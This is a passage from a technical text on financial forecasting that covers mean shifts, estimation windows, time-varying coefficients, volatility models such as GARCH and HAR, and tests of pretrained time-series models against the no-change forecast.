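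None of the methods avoids the first error after the mean shifts. After that, the old model is too low by 5 on average in every period, while the no-change forecast has already adapted. But when the mean has not shifted, the no-change forecast's mean squared error is one-third larger than the old model's, because it carries every temporary movement forward as if it were permanent. In this example, the no-change forecast does better over the long run if the old model is out of date more than 12 percent of the time.

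There is a simple rule for how large a shift must be. Let V be the variance of the series around its mean and δ the size of the shift. Then

Fitted model's advantage over no change, without a shift: (1 − ρ)²V

Its extra error after an unnoticed shift: (1 − ρ)²δ²

The no-change forecast is therefore more accurate after the shift if δ is larger than the standard deviation of the series around its mean, which is about 3.5 here. The same rule holds for forecasts several periods ahead, with ρ as the correlation over that horizon.

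The shift also has to last for the no-change forecast to beat the old model. If the series jumps to 110 for one period and then returns to 100, the no-change forecast has errors of 10 and −10, while the old model has errors of 10 and −5. A forecaster cannot immediately tell whether a jump will last.

Refitting the model helps only slowly if the forecaster keeps all the old data. With 100 observations before the shift and 10 after it, the overall average is only 100.9. But a regression fitted across both periods will tend to overestimate ρ, which moves its predictions closer to a no-change forecast.

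Clements and Hendry illustrate the mechanism with the amount of money people in the UK held in cash and checking accounts. Their model fitted well on data from 1964 to mid-1985. Banks had started paying interest on checking accounts in 1984, so people wanted to hold more money in them, but the model left this interest rate out. It then forecast falls in the inflation-adjusted money supply during the fastest rise on record, and almost all outcomes were outside its 95 percent forecast ranges. Converting the same estimated model to differences removed most of the bias.

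They also cite a test of the Norwegian central bank's model against a forecast that the latest growth rate would continue. The bank's model was more accurate when it forecast all 12 quarters at once. When the researchers divided the same period into three shorter forecasts, the simpler method was more accurate because it could start again from new data after each shift.

Changes that leave the mean unchanged do much less harm. If ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example above, the old model's mean squared error would rise by about 4 percent, and its errors would still average zero.

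The rule has different consequences for returns and for price levels. Returns have a ρ near zero, so repeating the latest monthly return would beat an outdated average only if the true average had shifted by more than one standard deviation, or 4.2 percentage points a month for the S&P 500. If the average fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, still forecasting 0.8 percent would raise the mean squared error by less than 1 percent.

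Shifts matter more for models that predict an exchange rate will move towards its purchasing power parity level. In the earlier invented example, a currency's temporary component had a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so an unnoticed 10 percent shift in the equilibrium would eliminate the model's advantage over the no-change forecast. That advantage was 11 percent of the mean squared error at three years but only 0.5 percent at one month, so losing it would matter little to a one-month forecaster.

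### How much history to use

A forecaster who suspects a break can discard older data, but a short history gives a noisier estimate. Suppose the average return shifted by δ exactly n months ago, and the forecaster is considering whether to include k months from before the shift. The estimated average then has an expected squared error of

δ²k²/(n + k)² + σ²/(n + k)

The first term is the bias from the old data, and the second is the estimation error. Leaving out the old data is better only if

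δ² > σ²(1/n + 1/k)

The right side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two periods' averages. So even if the forecaster knows the date of the break, dropping the old data improves the forecast only when the shift is large enough to give an expected t-statistic above 1.

The table applies the formula to returns with a standard deviation of 4.2 percent and a shift two years ago. Each figure is the amount that estimation adds to the mean squared error, as a percentage of the variance of returns.

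| Months of data used | No shift | Shift of 0.4 points | Shift of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 240 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 18.8% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 21.1% |

After the smaller shift, 50 years of mostly outdated data give a better forecast than two years of relevant data. Discarding a very long earlier history would not improve the forecast until about nine years after the break. If the new average return is 0.4 percent, a forecast of zero adds 0.9 percent, slightly less than any window in the table.

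In practice, the forecaster does not know the date or size of the break. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) reviews several ways of choosing an estimation window. Pesaran and Timmermann recommended combining data from before and after a break, and also tried averaging forecasts from many windows. In their simulations, such combinations worked well, especially when the break was small and hard to detect. If the average of the series changes gradually, the best weights on past observations decline exponentially with age, as in simple exponential smoothing.

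The best weights on past returns decline very slowly with age. If the expected monthly return moves each month by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, it typically changes by more than half a point in ten years. The earlier formula for the best smoothing weight, applied to returns instead of prices, then gives the latest month a weight of 1.2 percent, and the weights take almost five years to fall by half. A one-year window would be far too short, even though the expected return never stops changing.

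### Evidence that relationships change

Rossi's *Advances in Forecasting under Instability* cites work by Stock and Watson from 1996 and 2003 that found instability in a wide variety of macroeconomic and financial series. Other studies in her survey found that the coefficients of regressions predicting stock returns had breaks, and that returns were predictable in only a few parts of the sample. Oil prices, for example, were an important predictor of share prices in the 1970s but later lost their importance. In Rossi's own example, interest rate differences tracked changes in the dollar-pound rate somewhat better than a random walk until about 1990, and worse afterwards. She concludes that several predictors have substantial predictive content, but only sporadically, and that it is unclear whether forecasters can exploit it.

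Traders may cause some of these changes by exploiting the patterns they find until those patterns disappear. Rossi reports that the economist Allan Timmermann expects this process to leave only short periods of predictability.

A weak predictive relationship can appear to change over time even when it is constant. Suppose a predictor has a constant monthly R² of 0.5 percent, and its coefficient is estimated separately in each of five decades. The expected t-statistic in each decade is only 0.8. Each estimate has about a 22 percent chance of having the wrong sign and about a 12 percent chance of being statistically significant. Over the five decades, there is a 71 percent chance of at least one wrong sign and almost an even chance of at least one significant "pocket" of predictability.

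Formal break tests allow for this sampling error, so they are better evidence than a plot of good and bad periods. But they don't rule out data snooping, which Rossi mentions as another explanation. A predictor that worked only by luck will seem to stop working as soon as new data arrive.

Rossi also shows that a break in a coefficient is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. In the equation r = βz + ε, the signal's strength is β² times the variance of the predictor z. If β stays constant and z becomes twice as volatile, the signal-to-noise ratio quadruples. A test for a break in β would correctly find no break, even though the predictor had become much more useful. She therefore recommends testing directly whether forecast accuracy has changed.

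### Models with changing coefficients

Instead of choosing a window, a forecaster can let the coefficients change. A standard time-varying model treats each one as a random walk:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ωₜ

The variance of ω sets how quickly the coefficient can move. A higher variance lets the model adapt faster to a changing relationship, but it also makes the coefficient respond more to noise. Giacomini and Rossi (2014) conclude in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments* that modelling instability can help, depending on how the forecaster does it.

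In their exchange rate study, *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025) let the variance of ω rise and fall over time, so that a coefficient can stay nearly constant for years and then move quickly. They also added a switch for each coefficient that can set it to exactly zero and later turn it back on. The switch is a Markov process, so the chance of switching depends only on whether the coefficient is currently on or off.

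They applied this method to seven models, each with different predictors: interest rates, a Taylor rule, PPP, money and output, the oil price, the gold price, and the copper price. In the main test, the models forecast monthly changes in the dollar-pound rate from November 2000 to June 2017. The table shows the lowest and highest RMSE among the seven models, each divided by the RMSE of a random walk without drift.

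| Coefficients | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, using all past data | 0.987 to 1.031 | 0.991 to 1.016 |
| Changing, never exactly zero | 1.016 to 1.078 | 1.017 to 1.067 |
| Changing, with the zero switch | 0.984 to 0.991 | 0.969 to 0.990 |

The 12-month column shows the change during a single month one year ahead, not over the whole year, so it isn't comparable with Meese and Rogoff's twelve-month results.

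Without the switch, changing coefficients made the forecasts worse than a random walk for every predictor, but with it every model did slightly better than the random walk. The typical error at one month was about 1 percent smaller on average, equivalent to an R² of a little over 2 percent. Fan and colleagues report similar conclusions for the Canadian dollar and the yen and regard the results as decisive evidence against the random walk.

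The evidence for more accurate point forecasts is weaker than that. Few of the Diebold-Mariano tests of individual models were significant. A joint test of all seven models at 12 horizons gave a p-value of almost zero, but those 84 comparisons are far from independent because they use the same currency and nearly the same 200 months. The improvements are also suspiciously alike. Gold prices and PPP contain very different information, yet the one-month forecasts based on them had errors within 0.1 percent of each other. The gain may therefore come more from what the models share, such as an intercept that can change or switch off, than from the fundamentals. A version with the switching intercept and no fundamentals would help to settle this, but the published comparison does not include one.

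Fan and colleagues also used the switching method to combine forecasts from the seven constant-coefficient models. Over the last 100 months, the combination had a lower RMSE than the random walk at only three of the 12 horizons. Their data end in 2017, so a test on later data would show whether the individual models' gains have lasted.

### What instability adds to a weak signal

Bacchetta and van Wincoop's *On the Unstable Relationship between Exchange Rates and Macroeconomic Fundamentals* suggests that unstable relationships add little to the difficulty of forecasting exchange rates. In their model, traders are unsure how much each fundamental matters. When the exchange rate moves for some other reason, traders may blame a visible fundamental, which makes the relationship between the two unstable. Yet this instability had remarkably little effect on the ability to forecast out of sample.

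Bacchetta, van Wincoop and Beutler (2010), in *Can Parameter Instability Explain the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle?*, found that changing coefficients either had very little effect on forecasting performance or affected it in the wrong direction. They instead attribute the Meese-Rogoff puzzle to small-sample estimation bias.

Clements and Hendry seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that estimation error is a minor problem and shifts in the mean are the main one, because they are explaining forecast failure. By this they mean errors much larger than a model's past fit would suggest. In their terms, a return forecast that loses to the no-change forecast by 2 percent is poor but not a failure. Their argument also assumes a model with few coefficients relative to the amount of data. With ten useless predictors and 240 months of data, estimation error alone makes the mean squared error about 9 percent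 larger out of sample than in sample.

A weak signal is therefore enough to explain why fitted models struggle to forecast one-month returns and exchange rates, but a changing relationship makes the problem worse. Suppose a predictor has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 percent half of the time and no effect otherwise. A forecaster who could identify the active periods would have an average signal of 0.5 percent. A regression with a constant coefficient estimates half the active-period effect and captures only 0.25 percent. It therefore needs about 400 months of data to match the historical mean, compared with 199 months for a stable signal of 0.5 percent.

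Instability also limits how much a forecaster can gain by waiting for more data. If a relationship with a signal of 0.5 percent lasts only ten years, it ends before an ordinary regression has enough relevant data to match a naive forecast. Adding data from an earlier relationship may not help.

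## What changing volatility and heavy tails do to forecasts

The size of price movements changes over time, whether or not the relationships between predictors and returns do. A share index can have daily returns with a standard deviation of 1 percent for most of a year and 4 percent during a few weeks of crisis. This heteroscedasticity, often cited as a reason why prices are hard to forecast, makes the average return harder to estimate and rival forecasts harder to compare. It does not by itself make the average return unpredictable. Volatility is much easier to predict than returns.

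### Regularities in returns

*Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) describes statistical properties that returns share across many markets. A later paper by Cont restates two that matter for forecasting. Successive returns usually have no significant correlation, except over intervals shorter than about 20 minutes. But the sizes of returns, ignoring their signs, are positively correlated, and this correlation fades slowly, so large movements tend to follow large movements, in either direction. Returns also have heavy tails, so extreme movements are far more common than a normal distribution with the same variance would imply.

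In *Revisiting Cont's stylized facts for modern stock markets*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2025) asked whether Cont's eleven properties still held after two decades of new regulation and technology. Eight of them did in intraday returns on Dow Jones Industrial Average stocks between October 2018 and March 2019.

The persistence of volatility is easiest to see in realised variance, the sum of a day's squared five-minute returns. The correlations below come from Brini (2026), *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*.

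| Realised variance of | Correlation with the next day | Correlation 22 trading days later |
|---|---|---|
| 40 US shares (average) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| US dollar against Canadian dollar | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| S&P 500 futures | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Gold futures | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gold looks like an exception because of one extreme day. Brini reports the kurtosis of each series, a measure of how much extreme values dominate it. Dividing gold's kurtosis by the number of days shows that a single day accounts for at least 94 percent of the variance of the 16-year series, so any correlation among the other 4,205 days barely shows up.

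### Why changing volatility does not bias a regression

Suppose a predictor z has a constant effect β on the next return, while the volatility σ changes from day to day:

rₜ₊₁ = βzₜ + σₜ₊₁εₜ₊₁

The least-squares estimate of β is

β̂ = Σzₜrₜ₊₁ / Σzₜ² = β + Σzₜσₜ₊₁εₜ₊₁ / Σzₜ²

If the shocks ε average zero whatever values the predictor and the volatility take, the last term also averages zero, so β̂ is correct on average. The best forecast under squared error is still βz. Likewise, if a price follows a random walk whose steps vary in size, the latest price is still the best forecast.

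Volatility could help predict returns if investors demanded a higher average return in turbulent periods. But a more complicated volatility pattern does not by itself help a model predict the average return. This fits the good results of simple autoregressions in the artificial markets of *FinStressTS*.

### A year with five turbulent weeks

In a hypothetical year of 250 trading days, returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent on the 225 calm days and 4 percent on the 25 turbulent days. The average return is very small and is the same on both kinds of day.

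| | Calm days | Turbulent days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 225 | 25 |
| Variance of each return | 1 | 16 |
| Expected total squared error | 225 | 400 |
| Share of squared error | 36% | 64% |

A tenth of the days produce almost two-thirds of the squared error. Least squares chooses coefficients to minimize total squared error, so the fitted model depends heavily on those days, which add up to five weeks.

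Weighted least squares corrects this by dividing each squared error by that day's variance. A turbulent day then counts one-sixteenth as much as a calm one in an estimate of the average return. The table compares three estimates. Its last column gives the years of similar data needed for an average daily return of 0.03 percent to be two standard errors from zero.

| Estimate of the average daily return | Standard error after one year | Years needed |
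|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of all days | 0.100% | 44 |
| Average of the calm days only | 0.067% | 20 |
| Weighted average of all days | 0.066% | 20 |

An ordinary average is less accurate with the turbulent days included than without them. Taken over 250 days, it is only as accurate as an average of 100 calm days. Weighting the days reduces the variance of the estimate by 56 percent, which is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much data.

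The same calculation applies to a regression coefficient when the predictor's size is unrelated to volatility. A predictor with a monthly R² of 0.5 percent needed 199 months of data to match the historical mean. If monthly volatility followed the pattern in this example, a weighted regression would need only about 88 months, though that is still more than seven years of data for one predictor.

The gain from weighting is smaller in practice because the forecaster has to estimate each day's variance. Weighting can also give misleading results if the relationship being estimated differs between calm and turbulent periods. Filippou and colleagues' currency model improved most on the no-change forecast during financial turmoil, and a regression that gave those months little weight might have missed much of the signal.

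The example also produces heavy tails, even though returns are normally distributed within each regime. Over the whole year, returns have a standard deviation of 1.58 percent. A move of five standard deviations, or 7.9 percent, happens about once in 200 days. Under a single normal distribution with the same standard deviation, it would happen about once in 1.7 million days.

Changing volatility does not explain all extreme movements in real markets. According to the textbook section *Stylized facts*, daily returns still have heavy tails after a correction for volatility clustering. An ordinary average is therefore an inefficient estimate of the centre of returns, even when volatility is constant. If returns follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed model, the most efficient estimate has a variance 30 percent lower than the average's.

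### False significance

The usual formula for a regression's standard error assumes constant volatility. It can be badly wrong when the predictor, such as yesterday's return, is larger in magnitude on volatile days.

Suppose a researcher regresses each day's return on the previous day's, using 1,000 days with the same mix of calm and turbulent periods, and the returns are in fact uncorrelated. The usual formula gives the coefficient a standard error of 0.032, but the true value is 0.065, so a test that should find a false relationship 5 percent of the time will find one about 34 percent of the time.

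A robust standard error avoids the assumption by using each day's own squared residual e²:

SE² = Σzₜ²eₜ₊₁² / (Σzₜ²)²

This corrects the test but does not make the coefficient more accurate. If the researcher weights the data by dividing each pair of returns by the volatility of its regime before running the regression, the test is correct and the coefficient is also more accurate, with its standard error falling to 0.032.

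### Why two forecasts are hard to tell apart

Compare a forecast f of the next return with a forecast of zero. On any day, f reduces the squared error by

r² − (r − f)² = 2rf − f²

Suppose f is the ideal forecast, its standard deviation is 0.1 percent, and its size is unrelated to volatility. The average reduction in squared error is then 0.01 squared percentage points. In the two-regime example, the daily reduction has a standard deviation of 0.32, 32 times its average. It takes about 4,000 test days, or 16 years, for the average to reach two standard errors. If every day were calm, it would take 1,600 days.

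Turbulence also lowers R² when the signal stays the same. This forecast has an R² of 1 percent on calm days, 0.06 percent on turbulent days and 0.4 percent over the year. A study that includes a crisis can therefore report a much lower R² than one that doesn't, even if both models are equally good at forecasting the average.

The problem is worse for models whose forecasts grow with recent price movements. If f is a fixed fraction of yesterday's return, the 25 turbulent days account for 97 percent of the variance of the daily differences, so which model appears better can depend on those five weeks.

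A researcher can instead divide each day's difference by that day's variance. In the example with the ideal forecast, this shortens the required test from 16 years to seven. The weighted test measures accuracy relative to each day's volatility, so the model that scores best on it may not be the one with the lowest overall mean squared error.

### Why the last squared return is a poor volatility forecast

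A volatility forecast determines how uncertain the no-change forecast is, without moving it up or down. For an index at 5,500 points, the 95 percent range for the next day extends about 108 points either side of the latest price when daily volatility is 1 percent, and about 431 points when it is 4 percent.

The simplest volatility forecast repeats the latest squared return, just as the no-change forecast repeats the latest price. This works badly because a single squared return is a noisy estimate of the variance. If returns are normal with variance σ², the squared return has an average of σ² but a standard deviation of 1.41σ². On about a quarter of days, it is less than a tenth of the true variance.

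Suppose turbulent days come in long runs in the two-regime example. A forecaster who always knows the current regime has an R² of 28 percent for the next squared return, relative to a forecast of the long-run average. One who repeats the latest squared return has an R² of −45 percent. This volatility signal is far stronger than any known signal in daily returns, but the forecaster has to average squared returns over many days to detect it.

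Koopman's model of a random walk observed with noise, introduced earlier for prices, also gives the best amount of averaging for squared returns. The best smoothing weight α is close to 1 for prices but much lower for squared returns, because nearly all of the daily change in squared returns is noise. If the true variance typically changes by about 9 percent a day, the formula gives a weight of only 0.06 on the latest squared return.

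### Three simple volatility models

**The exponentially weighted moving average** (EWMA) applies simple exponential smoothing to squared returns. With v as the variance forecast,

vₜ₊₁ = αrₜ² + (1 − α)vₜ

With α = 0.06, the weight on a past day halves every 11 trading days.

**GARCH(1,1)** adds a return to a long-run average:

vₜ₊₁ = ω + arₜ² + bvₜ

When a + b is below 1, the long-run variance is V = ω/(1 − a − b), and the forecast for h days ahead is

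V + (a + b)ʰ⁻¹(vₜ₊₁ − V)

The EWMA is the special case of GARCH with ω = 0 and a + b = 1. Suppose both models forecast a volatility of 1 percent and then the price moves by 4 percent. The table uses α = 0.06 for the EWMA, and ω = 0.02, a = 0.06 and b = 0.92 for GARCH.

| Volatility forecast | Next day | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest squared return | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| EWMA | 1.38% | 1.38% |
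| GARCH(1,1) | 1.38% | 1.26% |

**HAR**, the heterogeneous autoregressive model, uses realised volatility, the square root of realised variance. It is an ordinary regression on the latest day's volatility and its averages over the past week and month:

σ̂ₜ₊₁ = β₀ + β₁σₜ + β₂(5-day average) + β₃(22-day average)

With coefficients of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.2, for example, the latest day has a weight of 48 percent, each of the four days before it 8 percent, and each of the remaining 17 days about 1 percent. Three coefficients and a constant can therefore give recent days most of the weight while keeping a long memory.

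Intraday data give a much more precise estimate of the latest day's variance. A US trading day has 78 five-minute returns. If volatility is constant within the day, the sum of their squares estimates the day's variance with a standard error of about 16 percent of the true value, compared with 141 percent for a single squared daily return. With the same 9 percent daily change in the true variance, the best smoothing weight on the latest day rises from 0.06 to 0.42.

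Log-HAR fits the same regression to the logarithm of volatility, which reduces the influence of extreme days. To convert a log forecast m back to volatility, it uses exp(m + s²/2), where s² is the variance of the regression's residuals.

These models are hard to beat partly because their exact weights matter little. In the smoothing example with daily returns, doubling or halving α from its best value raises the mean squared error by less than 2 percent. Tomorrow's squared return is so noisy that even a forecaster who knew today's true variance exactly would have an error only 6 percent lower than the EWMA's, and a more complex model could improve on it only within that margin.

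### Tests of more complex models

In 2005 Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde compared 330 models from the GARCH family. They found no evidence that any of them beat GARCH(1,1) on the dollar-mark exchange rate. But models that let volatility rise more after a price fall than after an equal rise clearly beat GARCH(1,1) on IBM's shares.

Brini's test includes much newer methods. It compares how well nine pretrained models and eight econometric ones forecast realised volatility one, five and 22 days ahead for 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. Brini gave the pretrained models only past volatility and did not train them further, but refitted the econometric models every day on the previous 1,000 days.

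The main measure is the QLIKE loss, where R is realised variance and v is the forecast:

QLIKE = R/v − ln(R/v) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect forecast and larger for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high by the same factor. A forecast of half the realised variance gives a loss of 0.31, and a forecast of twice the realised variance gives 0.19. The table shows each model's loss divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets, so a figure below 1 means a lower loss than Log-HAR's. The last two rows show machine-learning models trained on each asset separately.

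| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |
| LSTM | 1.047 | 1.224 | 1.196 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.171 | 1.367 | 1.274 |

Six of the nine pretrained models did not beat Log-HAR at any horizon. Only TTM beat it at all three horizons, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent. TTM was the smallest of the nine, with fewer than a million parameters.

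Most of that advantage at one and five days came from the average level of TTM's forecasts, not from following changes in volatility more closely. All the models tended to underestimate variance, partly because the square of average volatility is lower than average variance. When Brini rescaled each model's forecasts using that model's past errors, Log-HAR had a lower loss than TTM at one and five days, while TTM stayed ahead at 22 days.

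The ranking also depends on the measure. TimesFM 2.5 had a lower average mean squared error than Log-HAR at every horizon, by 0.7 to 4.8 percent, but a higher QLIKE loss at the two longer horizons. For an investor who adjusts a holding to keep its volatility constant, TTM's greater accuracy at the one-day horizon was worth about 0.02 percent of wealth a year before trading costs. A perfect forecast would have been worth about 0.46 percent more than Log-HAR's. After full trading costs, TTM's advantage rose to about 0.21 percent, mainly because its forecasts changed less each day and so required less trading.

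Brini's results also show how turbulent days can distort a least-squares fit. A HAR model fitted to realised variance had a one-day loss 18.7 percent higher than Log-HAR's, while HAR fitted to realised volatility matched Log-HAR. Variance is volatility squared, so extreme days have far more influence on the regression. HAR-J, which is also fitted to variance and adds a term for sudden price jumps, had an average loss 18.1 percent higher than Log-HAR's. Yet it was significantly worse on only 11 of the 50 assets in a Diebold-Mariano test, with more than 1,700 test days for each asset.

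In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026), one pretrained model beat HAR five minutes ahead but lost to an EWMA that was already part of its input. The paper cites a larger test by Zhong, Fu and Zhu (2026), in which pretrained models, including some trained further on the task, did not beat simple volatility benchmarks on 5,000 Chinese shares. Brini also found that further training did not consistently improve TTM or Sundial.

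Other researchers have found larger benefits from machine learning. Li and Tang (2025), in *Automated Volatility Forecasting*, used more than 100 predictors and five learning algorithms on S&P 100 stocks, and their system beat existing risk models at every horizon they tested. Brini also cites Christensen and colleagues (2023), whose neural networks used the same three inputs as HAR and had a mean squared error about 5 percent lower one day ahead. Brini's own networks, retrained on only 1,000 days at a time, did not reproduce that gain. Li and Tang's result suggests that adding information may improve a volatility model more than using the same past volatility more flexibly.

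## Neural networks and pretrained models against the no-change forecast

Neural networks can represent patterns that exponential smoothing and ARIMA models cannot, and a pretrained model starts with weights already fitted to many other series. Neither advantage has helped much in forecasting returns. In recent tests on shares, index futures and currencies, these models rarely beat the no-change forecast and often did clearly worse. They have done better at the different task of ranking shares against one another.

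### From a price history to a forecast

A neural network takes a window of recent prices or returns and forecasts the next value or the next several. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error over many past windows. Developers train a pretrained model in advance on series from many fields. A user can then apply the model to a new series without changing the weights (zero-shot forecasting) or train it further on the new data (fine-tuning).

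Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, describe how two of the best-known pretrained models work. Amazon's Chronos uses a method from language models. It divides each value in the series by the series' average absolute value, then rounds the result to the nearest of a fixed set of values, which serve as its vocabulary. The model estimates a probability for each possible next value, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. The average of many such draws can serve as the forecast. Google's TimesFM groups consecutive values into patches without rounding them and outputs the next block of values directly. Its basic version is trained to minimise squared error.

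The rounding in Chronos matters for prices. It rounds to values between about −15 and 15 times the average absolute value of the series. For example, 4,000 such values would be spaced 0.75 percent of the average price apart, so a typical daily movement of 1 percent would be little more than one step. If the input is returns, the steps are 0.75 percent of a typical return, which is fine enough.

### Flat forecasts and reused noise

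If a price is a random walk, a network trained well on squared error should forecast a nearly flat line at the latest price. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, argues that a better architecture can't change this, because the flat line is the best forecast under squared error.

A flexible model can do worse than the flat line by repeating noise from its training data. Andreoletti's proof uses an extreme case, a model that looks for the past window most similar to today's and forecasts that prices will now move as they did then. If prices are unpredictable, the earlier movement was noise with variance σ², and the coming movement will be new noise with the same variance. The forecast error is the difference between the two:

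Error = new noise − old noise

Variance of the error = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Over H steps, the expected total squared error is therefore at least 2Hσ². A linear model that multiplies the latest price by one estimated coefficient has an expected error of Hσ² plus a small amount that shrinks as the training data grow.

Most networks draw on more than one past window. If a model in effect averages the outcomes of m similar windows, the variance of its error is σ²(1 + 1/m), which is 10 percent above the minimum of σ² for m = 10 and 1 percent above it for m = 100. How closely a network approaches the no-change forecast, and how much noise it adds, therefore depends on how much data it has relative to its flexibility.

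Andreoletti tested the argument on the euro-dollar exchange rate, with prices every 30 seconds from the end of 2020 to July 2025. Each day, a model received 451 prices and forecast the next 30. A Transformer called PatchTST, trained on 811 days, had an average squared error 1.71 times that of the one-coefficient linear model, and it was less accurate on 92 percent of about 233 test days. (The paper's text describes these results as "nearly three times" and 94 percent, but its own calculations give the lower figures.)

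An error ratio between 1 and 2 fits the theory, and Andreoletti reports that larger networks did worse in preliminary experiments. But any forecast whose movements are unrelated to actual price changes has a larger error than a flat one, so the test doesn't show that the movements were copies of past noise. Also, 811 days is very little data for a Transformer.

### How large a forecast should be

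Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, give a simple rule for how much a forecast should move. Let ŷ be the forecasts and y the outcomes, both measured from their averages. The multiplier that minimises the squared error is

s = Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(ŷ)

and after this rescaling,

SD(sŷ) / SD(y) = |corr(ŷ, y)|

So if forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with returns, they should be 5 percent as large as the returns. The earlier ceiling on R² implied the same for an ideal forecast, but this rule holds for any forecast.

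It also follows that a forecast with some real information can easily lose to a forecast of zero. If A is the size of the forecasts relative to the returns and c is their correlation, the squared error relative to a zero forecast is

1 − 2Ac + A²

The forecasts have a smaller squared error than the zero forecast only if the ratio of their size to that of the returns is less than twice their correlation with the returns. With a correlation of 0.05, they must be less than a tenth as large as the returns. If they were half as large, their squared error would be 20 percent larger than the zero forecast's.

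Wan and colleagues tested these ideas on hourly returns of 1,000 US shares from 2015 to early 2026. Each model received the last 96 observations for one share and forecast the next. To measure how well the forecasts ranked the shares, the researchers calculated the correlation between forecasts and returns across all the shares for each hour. They trained the same small Transformer in three ways: to minimise squared error, to maximise this correlation, and to do both with a combined objective they call Calibrank. The last row of the table gives results for forecasting changes in trading volume instead of returns.

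| Target and training objective | Size of forecasts relative to outcomes | Average correlation across shares | Squared error relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 | 1 |
| Returns, correlation | 25.3 | 0.124 | 980 |
| Returns, Calibrank | 1.84 | 0.126 | 3.3 |
| Volume, squared error | 0.39 | 0.53 | not comparable |

The network trained on squared error gave almost flat forecasts for returns but not for volume. The architecture, shares and test period were the same, so the difference comes from how predictable the target is. Two pretrained models, Chronos and TimesFM, showed a similar pattern on the 97 test configurations of GIFT-Eval, the general benchmark described earlier. Their forecasts were about three-quarters as large as the outcomes on the 65 most predictable configurations, but less than 6 percent as large on the six least predictable.

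Training on squared error also produced worse rankings of the shares than training on correlation. A model that forecast every conditional mean perfectly would be the best at both tasks, but an imperfect model can reduce its squared error without improving its ranking. In a two-share example from Wan and colleagues, changing only how each share's forecast relates to the other share's outcome lowers the average correlation from 0.37 to 0.03 and leaves the squared error at 1.40. Adding the ranking objective improved the average correlation for all 12 other architectures they tested, from a mean of 0.062 to 0.123, but raised the mean squared error by about a third.

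Wan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between ranking and calibration, meaning forecasts of the right size. Much of this trade-off looks avoidable. They say forecasts should ideally be as large as the returns, but by their own rule, forecasts with a correlation of 0.126 should be about an eighth as large as the returns. Calibrank's forecasts were about 15 times too large. Dividing them by 15 would leave the ranking unchanged and might make the squared error lower than that of the network trained on squared error. A forecaster could estimate the divisor from earlier data.

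The ranking signal may be hard to exploit. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices creates small reversals in recorded returns, which a model can learn even if no one can profit from them. The study's simulated portfolios did not include trading costs.

### Five pretrained models on index futures

Upadhyay, whose volatility results appear in the previous section, ran the most carefully controlled test of pretrained models on returns. The test used Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, which are among the most heavily traded contracts in the world. Without further training, five models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes from the last 400 one-minute observations.

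Each model received the data in four forms: prices, log returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and returns measured each time a fixed number of contracts had traded (a "volume clock"). Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets give 160 cases. A model counted as beating the no-change forecast only if its mean absolute error was at least 0.5 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval entirely below the no-change error.

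Upadhyay fixed the models, data splits and rules before looking at the results, then scored all the forecasts on data from January 2025 to spring 2026. In all 160 cases, the model's forecast did worse than the no-change forecast, even at the favorable end of the 95 percent interval.

| Input | Error relative to no change |
|---|---|
| Prices | 1.02 to 1.15 |
| Log returns, with or without volatility scaling | 1.007 to 2.07 |
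| Volume clock | 1.07 to 139 |

The models did so badly with the volume clock partly because they had to forecast hundreds of steps ahead, far beyond the range they were built for. A second test on 39 days in September and October 2026, without the volume clock, gave the same result in all 120 cases. The analysis plan was stored locally, not with an independent registry, so readers must rely on Upadhyay's records of when it was fixed.

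Most of the error came from forecasting movements that were too large. When Upadhyay multiplied the return-based forecasts by the factor that worked best on the development data, the best error ratios fell to between 0.9965 and 1.002. This made the forecasts about as accurate as the no-change forecast, but none reached the required 0.5 percent improvement. The models also forecast movements of about the same size when Upadhyay replaced the signs of the real returns with random ones, so the size of a forecast was a poor guide to whether there was anything to predict.

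Kronos, a model built for finance, did no better. Its developers pretrained it on more than 12 billion records of market prices and volumes, but its error on Nasdaq futures at 30 minutes was 72 percent larger than that of the no-change forecast. Fine-tuning it on Nasdaq data increased the gap to 99 percent. Training the same architecture from scratch on the Nasdaq data reduced the gap to 10 percent, or 8 percent after some tuning.

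### Measures that suggested skill

The same forecasts scored well on several common measures. The correlation between forecast and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every model, but it was at least as high for the no-change forecast, as in Sitaula and Opitz's test.

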